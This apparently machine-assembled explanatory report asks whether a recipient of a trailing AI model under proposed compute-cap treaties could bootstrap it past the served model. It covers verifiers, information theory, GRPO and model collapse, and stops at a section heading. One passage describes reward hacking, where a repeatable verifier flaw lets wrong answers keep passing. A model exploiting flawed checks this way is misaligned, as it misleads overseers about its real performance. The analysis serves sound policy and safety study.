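# Can a Weaker AI Model's Own Output Be Used to Train a Stronger One?

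## What a recipient of a trailing model has and what it lacks

A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training, determine what it writes. Developers used to train models mainly on text written by people, but now they also use text written by models. One common procedure is to sample many answers from a model, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on those. This is called bootstrapping when the model being trained wrote the answers itself or is at least as strong as the model that did.

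How far bootstrapping can go matters for some proposed international agreements on AI. Under these proposals, countries would accept limits on training and in return get to use a model that trails the frontier (the strongest models at the time). The trade assumes that a recipient cannot easily get around the limits by turning the trailing model into a much stronger one.

### Limits on training, in exchange for access

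The idea of pairing restrictions with access comes from nuclear diplomacy. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same agreement, citing the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), included an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the article only required the parties to work out the measures in good faith.

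In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of benefit a provider can share. The first is development resources, such as data, computing power, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through applications, through an API (an interface by which a customer's software sends text to a model and gets text back) or by publishing the model. The third is money, from company profits or tax revenue. A provider can share any of these on the condition that the recipient follows safety rules. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that sharing development resources helps more countries build their own AI, which raises proliferation concerns, while sharing access might be relatively tractable, provided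 someone guards against misuse.

Access therefore looks like the natural thing to offer in an agreement meant to limit training. The provider lets the recipient use a model but keeps the means of making one. It can hold back further by serving an older or weaker model than its best. Something like this already happens without a treaty. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic, a leading American developer, from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such restrictions can also change quickly. The request to withhold unreleased models from the UK agency lasted only weeks, if the Telegraph's account, cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), is right.

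The most concrete text on the limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and would have to use techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly three times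 the upper limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about thirty models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025.

Post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training, has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, so a recipient could use only a tenth as much compute to update such a model as to train a new one. Scher and colleagues explain the choice by noting that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are public and nobody can stop people from running them, but inspectors can hope to prevent large modifications.

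The draft covers bootstrapping. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and iterative self-play, and its list of frontier methods includes data generation. But parties may still run existing models and obtain exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. They may also keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside the monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Parties may train freely below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of text. By that rule, 10²² FLOP is too little for a frontier run but enough to train a model of 30 billion weights on some 55 billion tokens, or about five million worked solutions of ten thousand tokens each.

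*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that models will keep improving under a cap on computation, because training data and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to address this. If bootstrapping works, a recipient could use a model it already has to produce better training data, and so improve its models despite the cap.

It also affects whether a trailing model is safe to serve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) would let states keep running existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But its definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any system that someone could modify into a dangerous one, or into one that helps build a dangerous one. A trailing model that a recipient could bootstrap far enough would meet that definition, even if it was harmless when delivered.

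### How developers train and score a model

A developer first trains a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes the model more likely to write text like them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This doesn't require examples of good answers. The verifier can be an answer key, a test suite for code, a proof checker, another model or the model itself. One complete attempt, including its intermediate reasoning and any use of tools, is called a rollout. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

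Suppose a model produces sixteen rollouts on a mathematics problem and three match the answer key. RLVR adjusts the weights to make the three more likely and the other thirteen less likely. A simpler method discards the thirteen and fine-tunes on the three. If all sixteen are wrong, the developer gets nothing from that problem with either method, because there is no correct rollout to reinforce or copy.

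Researchers therefore use two measures of a model's success. Pass@1 is its accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 90%, 50%, 10% and 0% chance per attempt of solving four test problems, its expected pass@1 is the average, 37.5%. With ten attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve the first two, has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving the third, and will never solve the fourth, so its expected pass@10 is about 66%. With a hundred attempts, it will almost certainly solve the third too, which raises the score to about 75%. Bootstrapping uses the difference between 37.5% and 75%, which comes from correct answers that the model can already write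 but usually does not. Using those answers requires a way to identify them, which pass@k assumes is available.

### Three kinds of access

Dennis and colleagues treat access as one option among three, but for bootstrapping the form of access matters a great deal.

Under text-only access, the recipient sends prompts and reads replies, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an allied AI project under American leadership, includes this kind of access through a central API for users in all participating countries.

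Other recipients have the same text output and also a model of their own that they can train. They can download a model with public weights, so they don't need to get one from the provider or develop it domestically. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes developers increasingly starting from Qwen or DeepSeek, two Chinese families of such models, when they want a model to download and modify. Having both the output and a trainable model is probably the realistic case for a country with some chips and some engineers.

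The provider may also place the served model's weights on hardware in the recipient's country, under supervision. In a similar variant of the allied-project proposal, a licensed entity in a participating state receives the model and offers it to local users.

A recipient can update the served model only with supervised weights. A recipient with text alone has no model to train, and one who also has a model of their own can train only that model. Providers can also sell fine-tuning through an API, where the customer supplies examples and the provider adjusts a private copy of the served model. This in effect gives the recipient a restricted form of supervised weights, and the provider sees the training data.

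A recipient that holds weights under supervision may still have no right to train them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review ways to let a data centre run models while hindering training. One method they find promising is to limit the bandwidth into and out of each group of chips. Sending the text a model reads and writes takes very little bandwidth, whereas training across many groups requires them to exchange large volumes of weight adjustments. However, they designed the scheme against very large initial training runs, and they acknowledge that agreements may later need to cover post-training. An update by bootstrapping is a form of post-training and can be small.

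A recipient that has its own model could improve it by bootstrapping or by distillation. Bootstrapping trains a model on its own outputs, or on those of a model no stronger, so any gain has to come from selection and practice. Distillation trains a model to imitate another, usually stronger, model, so the gain comes from the teacher. If the recipient's model starts out weaker than the served one, training it on the served model's answers is at first distillation, and even an impressive improvement may only mean that it is catching up. According to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is part of the reason the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models. The harder question for the bargain over trailing models is what happens after the recipient's model has caught up with the served one.

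### What a bootstrapping loop needs

A loop of sampling, checking and training needs tasks, a generator to attempt them, a verifier to judge the attempts, weights the recipient can change, and computing power for both sampling and training.

| Ingredient | Text output only | Text output and a trainable model of the recipient's own | Served weights on supervised hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Served model, within the provider's usage limits | Served model and the recipient's own | Served model |
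| Tasks | Not supplied, though the served model can draft some | Not supplied, though either model can draft some | Not supplied, though the served model can draft some |
| Verifier | Not supplied, though the served model can act as a judge | Not supplied, though either model can act as a judge | Not supplied, though the served model can act as a judge |
| Trainable weights | None | The recipient's own model | The served model, if the supervisor permits updates |
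| Compute | The provider's, for sampling | The provider's for sampling, the recipient's for sampling and training | The supervised chips, for permitted work |

No form of access comes with good tasks or a reliable verifier. A recipient can ask the served model to invent problems and mark the answers, but the quality of the marking then depends on the model the recipient is trying to surpass. Without any selection, repeated training on generated text risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. In some fields the recipient can supply tasks and a verifier cheaply, for example from textbooks with answer keys or programs with test suites. In others it would have to build environments, which include tasks, the software they run in and a verifier that scores them. Whether the trade is safe depends largely on how much those environments cost.

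Text-only access does not provide the weights that the list requires, but a recipient with a good verifier can still sample a hundred answers, check them and use one that passes. In the four-problem example, this raises effective accuracy from 37.5% to 75%, at up to a hundred times the cost per answer. Because no weights change, this does not count as training under the MIRI draft. Training would let the recipient get such answers on the first attempt and, with luck, on problems it has no way to check.

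Compute is harder to classify than the table makes it look. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that most of the running time of such training goes to generating rollouts rather than adjusting weights. Generating rollouts is the same kind of work as ordinary use of a model, which the draft agreement permits. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which could cover the sampling inside a reinforcement-learning run or only the updates. Sampling takes about two operations per weight per token and training about six, so a recipient who keeps one answer in ten uses about twenty operations on sampling for every six on training. A limit that counts both allows less than a quarter as much training as the same limit applied only to the updates.

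### Three meanings of "past the served model"

If a recipient completes the loop and reports a model better than the one it received, that result could mean any of three things. The published evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

It could mean better accuracy on a single attempt. If training raises the chances of solving the four problems from 90%, 50%, 10% and zero to 99%, 95%, 80% and zero, pass@1 rises from 37.5% to 68.5%. The new model succeeds more often on the first three problems, but it solves none that the old model couldn't solve in a hundred tries.

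It could mean that the new model solves problems the served model could not, such as the fourth. This stronger claim is hard to establish, because no finite number of failures shows that the chance of success is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,000, and most experimenters would record it as unable. So "could not solve" always means "did not solve within so many samples", and a sceptic can ask for more samples.

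The two claims are also hard to separate on long tasks. If a job has 200 steps that must all succeed, with no chance to repair an error, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job less than once in a billion attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in about 13% of attempts. The second model does nothing new at any single step, but a user would reasonably say that it can do a job the first could not. So a government should not dismiss a gain in single-attempt accuracy as a mere refinement.

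Finally, it could mean that the recipient has caught up with the frontier. The comparison is then with the provider's best model rather than the served one, so the size of the original gap matters as much as the gain, as does the agreement's effect on everyone else. If the provider goes on training, the recipient has to improve faster than the provider, which can use the same loop with a stronger starting generator and more compute. If the agreement freezes training for all parties, as the MIRI draft would, even slow progress by the recipient narrows the gap. Better methods would then help the recipient as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year. Catching up matters to a provider worried about its lead, but a provider worried about a particular dangerous capability needs to know whether the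 loop can get a recipient to that capability, which could happen while the recipient is still far behind the frontier.

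## Theory: what selecting among a model's own samples can add

### The argument that a closed loop gains nothing

It seems that training a model on its own output shouldn't improve it, since everything in the output came from the model. Information theory has an exact version of this worry, called the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If someone computes C from B without access to A, then I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B), so processing B can lose information about A but cannot add any.

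Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a model that writes its own questions and trains on its own answers. Let X be the capability the developer wants the model to acquire, which one can picture as the answer key to a set of problems. Let Pₜ be the weights after t rounds, and Qₜ the data that the model generates with those weights. The next weights, Pₜ₊₁, depend only on Pₜ, Qₜ and random noise, so the quantities form a chain:

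X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁

Because Qₜ comes entirely from Pₜ and noise, Pₜ and Qₜ together contain no more information about X than Pₜ does alone. So I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X), and the same holds in every later round. Wang and colleagues call this generative containment. It applies to any method of generating the data and training on it.

The result assumes that generation and training use no signal about X apart from the model's weights. A developer who saves sixteen versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score already violates this assumption, because the choice can add up to four bits from the test's answer key. The assumption also fails when a recipient trains its own model on the served model's answers, because the served model is then a second source of information about X. In that case, the limit is the combined information in the two models. Distillation can therefore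 still work, and the combined model can be better than either one if each contains information the other lacks.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion from the training objective. If a new model R learns to predict text sampled from an old model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output and D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far R's probabilities are from Q's. Training cannot change H(Q), and D(Q‖R) has its minimum, zero, only when R equals Q. So the best possible result of training on unfiltered output is an exact copy of the old model. For the new model to improve on the old one, something must make the training data differ usefully from the old model's ordinary output.

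### A verifier brings in outside information

A verifier can do this because its verdict depends on the correct answer as well as the attempt, so some information about X reaches the training data without passing through the weights. Wang and colleagues accept that ground-truth verification breaks their assumption. Zenil and colleagues give the example of chess and Go programs, which can generate all the games they train on while the rules determine who won. A proof checker can likewise reject an invalid derivation however confident the model was. In these cases, the share of human-written training material can fall to zero and the training data will still carry information from outside the model. A recipient who asks the served model to mark its own answers gets no such outside information, because the marks also come from the model's weights.

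The amount of information added this way depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 on each attempt. The chance that 64 attempts include at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If p is 0.0001, the chance is under 1%, and the developer would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

The average information in one verdict, from a verifier that makes no mistakes, is

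H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is about 0.14 bits at p = 0.02. Most verdicts are failures, which the developer expected anyway and which carry only 0.03 bits each. A pass carries 5.6 bits. At p = 0.0001 the average falls to 0.0015 bits, and it is highest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. This is one reason to train on problems of middling difficulty.

A million verdicts at p = 0.02 carry at most 141,000 bits, or about 18 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 3,000-word document. The attempts themselves, at ten thousand tokens each, would total ten billion tokens. The model writes the solutions and the verdicts only determine which ones to keep, so the verifier contributes very little of the training data's content.

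### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

Let t be the probability that the verifier passes a correct answer and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. Out of all attempts, a share pt are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of kept answers that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.95, this gives the following results.

| Model's success rate p | Correct among kept answers, f = 0.05 | Correct among kept answers, f = 0.001 |
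|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 28% | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 9% |

A verifier that wrongly passes one bad answer in twenty is good enough when the model is right half the time, but it produces a mostly wrong training set when the model is right one time in fifty. The verifier must therefore have a much lower false-positive rate on hard problems, which are the ones that matter for surpassing the served model, than on easy ones.

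Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 19 when f is 0.05. The training set is still mostly wrong, but a new model that reproduced the kept answers exactly would be right 28% of the time, compared with 2% for the model that produced them. Each further round would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising accuracy to 88% after the second round and 99% after the third. On this calculation, a mediocre verifier is enough if the developer can run several rounds.

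But that assumes the verifier's mistakes are random, so that a wrong answer which passes once will probably fail the next time. Many mistakes are repeatable instead. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty input will pass the same faulty program every time. Suppose that 5% of the model's wrong answers always pass and the rest always fail. Accuracy after the first round is again 28%. But every wrong answer left in the training data will now always pass, so the second round removes none of them, while the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers. Accuracy slips to 27% and never recovers. This is the simplest form of reward hacking, and it happens even if the model doesn't search for a flaw in the verifier. A recipient with an unreliable verifier therefore needs to know whether its errors are random or repeatable, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

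### Why more computation can help without new information

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard something is to work out. A person in a sealed room cannot learn who won yesterday's election by thinking, but they can learn whether 2,147,483,647 is prime by working it out from facts they already knew. The data processing inequality rules out only the first kind of learning.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a search problem. A list of n positions contains a single 1, at a random place, and zeros everywhere else. The list fully determines where the 1 is, so in Shannon's sense anyone who holds the list has all log₂ n bits of information about the location. A reader who has time to inspect only b positions has

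log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. For a list of 1,024 positions, this is zero before the search starts, 5.5 bits after inspecting half the list, and the full 10 bits at the end. The information in the list never changed. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality sets a ceiling on all methods but does not tell anyone which method will get closest to it with limited time and memory. They are sceptical of a runaway process of AI self-improvement, so it is significant that they do not think the inequality is enough to rule one out.

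Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computation can get out of data. In information theory, deterministic processing cannot increase information. They call this a seeming paradox and attribute it partly to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing capacity. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply the measure to models that train on their own tasks and answers.

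The measure works by compression. Take all the predictive models P that fit within a given size and a given amount of computation per prediction. For a dataset D, find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(D)],

where |P| is the length of the model's own description and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. The description length of the winning model is the epiplexity of D, or its learnable information. It represents structure that the learner can absorb and reuse. The encoding cost that remains is whatever still looks random to that learner. Data that is too easy has little of either. Data that is too hard has a lot of apparent randomness and little structure that the learner can find, though a stronger learner might find more in the same data.

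Liu and colleagues use one-way functions to explain how a model could produce useful data for itself. These functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual example. If a one-way function gives each input a different output, the input and output determine each other, so neither leaves any uncertainty about the other in Shannon's sense. But for a learner with limited computation, predicting the input from the output leaves at least c log n more bits of uncertainty than the reverse, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. A model can exploit milder asymmetries by picking an answer, computing the problem from it, and then practising going from the problem to the answer. This produces problems with known correct answers using very little computation. A true one-way function would be useless for practice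 because no amount of training would let the model reverse it, so the harder direction must still be one the model can learn.

They also ran small experiments with tasks about computer programs. A model had to predict a program's output from its input, recover an input from the output, or write a program to fit given inputs and outputs. Program-writing tasks, where the answer is hardest to infer from the information given, produced substantially more learnable information than the other two kinds. Stronger models also wrote tasks with more learnable information. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing, while the model got worse at solving the tasks and proposed less varied ones.

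So the theory allows a closed loop to improve for a while but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues argue that a lasting loop needs tasks that keep pace with the solver, a model or thinking time that grows, and new material from outside. A recipient with its own model can enlarge it, but one with supervised weights may be unable to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is new and that few people have tested it, and that a dataset can have plenty of learnable structure that is of no use for the task at hand. Their proposal also works only in fields where answers are easy to check.

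### Sharpening, and its dependence on coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a more precise account of what a model can gain without an outside verifier. In a process they call sharpening, the model scores its own responses, and training moves probability towards those with high scores. In the simplest version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

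Sharpening can help even though it relies on probabilities the model already had, because a language model writes one token at a time. Finding its most probable complete response can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Suppose a model gives a correct solution a probability of 0.02 and spreads the rest over thousands of wrong ones, none above 0.001. The correct solution is the most likely single response, yet ordinary sampling produces it only about once in fifty attempts. Sampling many responses, keeping the most probable and fine-tuning on it can bring the model close to giving the right answer every time. If one of the wrong solutions had a probability of 0.03, the same procedure would train the model to give that one instead. Sharpening makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy only where its most probable response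 is a good one.

To state the result in symbols, let π(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and let y\*(x) be its most probable response. A new model counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. How hard this is to achieve depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = E[1 / π(y\*(x) | x)],

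where the average runs over prompts. If the model gives its best response a probability of 0.02 on every prompt, C is 50. If the probability is 0.0001, C is 10,000. Because C averages the reciprocals, the worst prompts dominate it. With a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half, C is still about 5,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that there are classes of models for which any method that learns only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities needs at least on the order of

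C log|Π| / (ε²(1 + log(C/ε)))

samples to make the most probable response more likely than not on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Here |Π| is the number of candidate models that the method chooses among. They also show that fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum when δ is fixed. So the number of samples goes up roughly in proportion to C, and a model that finds its best response 200 times less often needs about 200 times as many samples.

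The bound has gaps, some of which are noted in the paper itself. It is a worst-case result, so a particular model may need far fewer samples. A method that draws more samples on the prompts that need them can reduce the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately tries unfamiliar responses can replace C with a different quantity, which depends on how much trying one response reveals about others. This quantity is much smaller than C in favourable cases, but gives no advantage in the worst case.

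Since y\*(x) is the model's favourite response and may be wrong, a separate result is needed for training against an outside verifier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, provide one for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the starting model gives that response a probability of α, training can raise it to 1 − ε using a number of verdicts that grows in line with

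(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The margin γ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the alternatives. They show that no method can do much better in general.

The number of verdicts needed is therefore manageable for problems on which the starting model has a reasonable chance. But when the model does little better than guessing, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that in the worst case this number grows exponentially with the length of the response. If a response has N tokens and each could be any of k possibilities, a random guess is right with probability k⁻ᴺ. A recipient could double its computing power many times and still make no progress on such a problem this way.

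### When every attempt fails

Standard training software runs into the same limit in a more direct way. A widely used form of RLVR, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of G attempts at a problem and compares each attempt with the group's average. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + c),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The software then changes the weights in the direction

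Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

which makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely.

In the earlier example of sixteen attempts with three successes, the average reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each success gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each failure about −0.5. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so rᵢ − r̄ is zero for every attempt. All the advantages are then zero, and so is their sum. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive this result and call such a set of attempts a zero-advantage group. The same happens if all sixteen succeed, because every reward then equals the average of 1.

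The model learns from a group of samples only if the group contains both successes and failures. If each sample succeeds with probability p, a group of G samples contains both with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. For groups of sixteen, that is 28% at p = 0.02 and 0.16% at p = 0.0001. In the second case, more than 99.8% of the computation used on the problem has no effect.

Only the part of the update that depends on reward disappears. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and this still changes the weights. An algorithm that compared each attempt with a fixed positive score, instead of the group's average, would make all sixteen failed attempts less likely, but knowing sixteen things that don't work helps little when there are billions of others to try.

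Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a prediction in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* and tested it on small models trained from scratch to play a text puzzle. In the puzzle, a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, such as a key that opens a chest, but in some problems it never works and the player has to switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the starting model switched at the right moment. They used the chance that one attempt at a problem switches and wins to calculate the chance that a group of attempts contains at least one such win. Adding up these chances for all the groups in a training run gives the expected number of groups with such a win before training begins.

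The expected number of successful groups predicted well whether a run would learn to switch. Runs with about 35 had an even chance of learning it, those with 10 had a one-in-ten chance, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. When the starting model's training data showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 learned it, so the switch could be learned at that level with a larger budget. The models had at most 85 million weights, and the figure of 35 is specific to the puzzle and the training settings, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a full-sized language model.

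### Ways round the limit

The calculations above mostly hold p fixed, treat each problem separately and score only the final answer. A recipient can change all three.

Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If the recipient also has one-step problems of the same kind, sixteen attempts at one of them have an 81% chance of including a success, so the recipient can train the model on those first. Once this has raised the model's success rate per step from 10% to 38%, its chance of solving the four-step problem is about 2%, which is high enough for ordinary training to work. This approach requires easier problems that use the same steps. Cai and colleagues use a version of it in which they regularly measure how many attempts the current model needs for each problem and choose the next training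 problems accordingly.

Checking each step helps even more, because the model can retry a step until it passes before moving on. If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of passing, the model needs about 40 single-step attempts on average, compared with about 10,000 attempts at the whole problem. More generally, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with a verdict after every token, the number of verdicts needed grows in proportion to the length of the response rather than exponentially. This requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work. Proof checkers can do this in mathematics, but an answer key can only be used to check the final answer.

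The recipient can also give the model hints. If the model sees the first three steps of a worked solution, only one step remains and the success rate is back to 10%. The recipient can then show fewer steps as the model improves. Cai and colleagues instead use a few complete solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they fine-tune on solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of the model's ability, then return to reinforcement learning. They report an average gain of 9.8 percentage points in pass@256. The teacher is an outside signal, and the served model can be the teacher only until the recipient's model catches up with it. After that, the hints would have to come from elsewhere, such as textbooks or the recipient's own experts.

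The last assumption, that a model learns about each problem separately, is the hardest to assess in theory. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of trying something else after repeated failure. If skills carry over like this, a model can learn to solve a problem even when all its training attempts at that problem failed. The puzzle made this easy, since every obstacle followed the same pattern. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that researchers working with full-sized models disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen abilities the models already have.

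## Theory and simulation: when training on generated data makes models worse

Most of the calculations above concern loops that select among a model's outputs. Other researchers skip selection and train each new model on whatever the last one produced, good or bad. Over repeated rounds the models often get worse, which is the model collapse mentioned earlier. If collapse were the usual result of training on generated data, a provider would have little reason to worry about a recipient bootstrapping a trailing model.

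### Why an unfiltered loop loses variety

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or Gaussian, with variance σ². Draw n numbers from it, estimate the mean and variance from those numbers, draw n new numbers from the estimated distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean is closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean is. Its expected value is

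((n − 1)/n) σ².

Each round starts from the previous estimate, so the shrinkage compounds. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

Correcting the estimate for this bias keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't stop the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. If one round halves the variance and the next raises it by half, the two percentage changes average to zero, but only 75% of the original variance remains.

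Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, work this out for a Gaussian whose mean is known. After T rounds, the expected squared error of the variance estimate is

((1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1) σ⁴,

which grows without limit, even though the variance itself almost certainly ends up near zero. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse. The average is misleading in the maximum-likelihood example too. After 100 rounds it stands at 37%, but the median run has only about 13% of its variance left.

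Larger samples slow the process. Xu and colleagues show that when each round estimates only the mean, the expected squared error is the sum of 1/n over all rounds so far, where n is each round's sample size. This error grows steadily if n stays fixed, but if n doubles every round, it never exceeds twice the error of the first estimate. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased.

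Rare cases disappear first. If a kind of sentence makes up 0.1% of the data and each round of the loop draws 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that the first draw contains none of that kind. A model that reproduces its training data exactly would then never write that kind of sentence again. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing it is about 84%, compared with about 18% for a kind that starts at 1% of the data and almost zero for one that starts at 10%. If the loop runs long enough, only one kind of sentence remains.

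Correct answers to hard problems are also rare in a model's output. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a training set of 3,000 of its unfiltered attempts has a 74% chance of containing no correct solution. Filtering out wrong attempts increases the share of any correct solutions in the training data.

This kind of drift is slow with large samples. At 10,000 samples a round, 100 rounds remove only about 1% of the expected variance. But developers often make a model favour its more likely continuations, which cuts off the rare ones every round however many samples they draw. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated a Gaussian loop with this kind of bias, also with 10,000 samples a round, and the variance collapsed quickly. If the bias removes a tenth of the variance each round, 35% is left after ten rounds.

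### The best-known experiment on language models

Shumailov and colleagues published their results in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. OPT-125m is a Meta model with 125 million weights, and it was already small and old by then. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and collected the predictions into a dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset and produced the data for the one after. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds and published sample outputs up to the ninth generation.

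They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That range is hard to reconcile with the first model's mean of 34, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

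Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. For example, when given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model as well as in a Gaussian, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers generated the data with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, and trained on every prediction, however bad. Even so, the later models learned some of the original task.

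### Replacing the original data or adding to it

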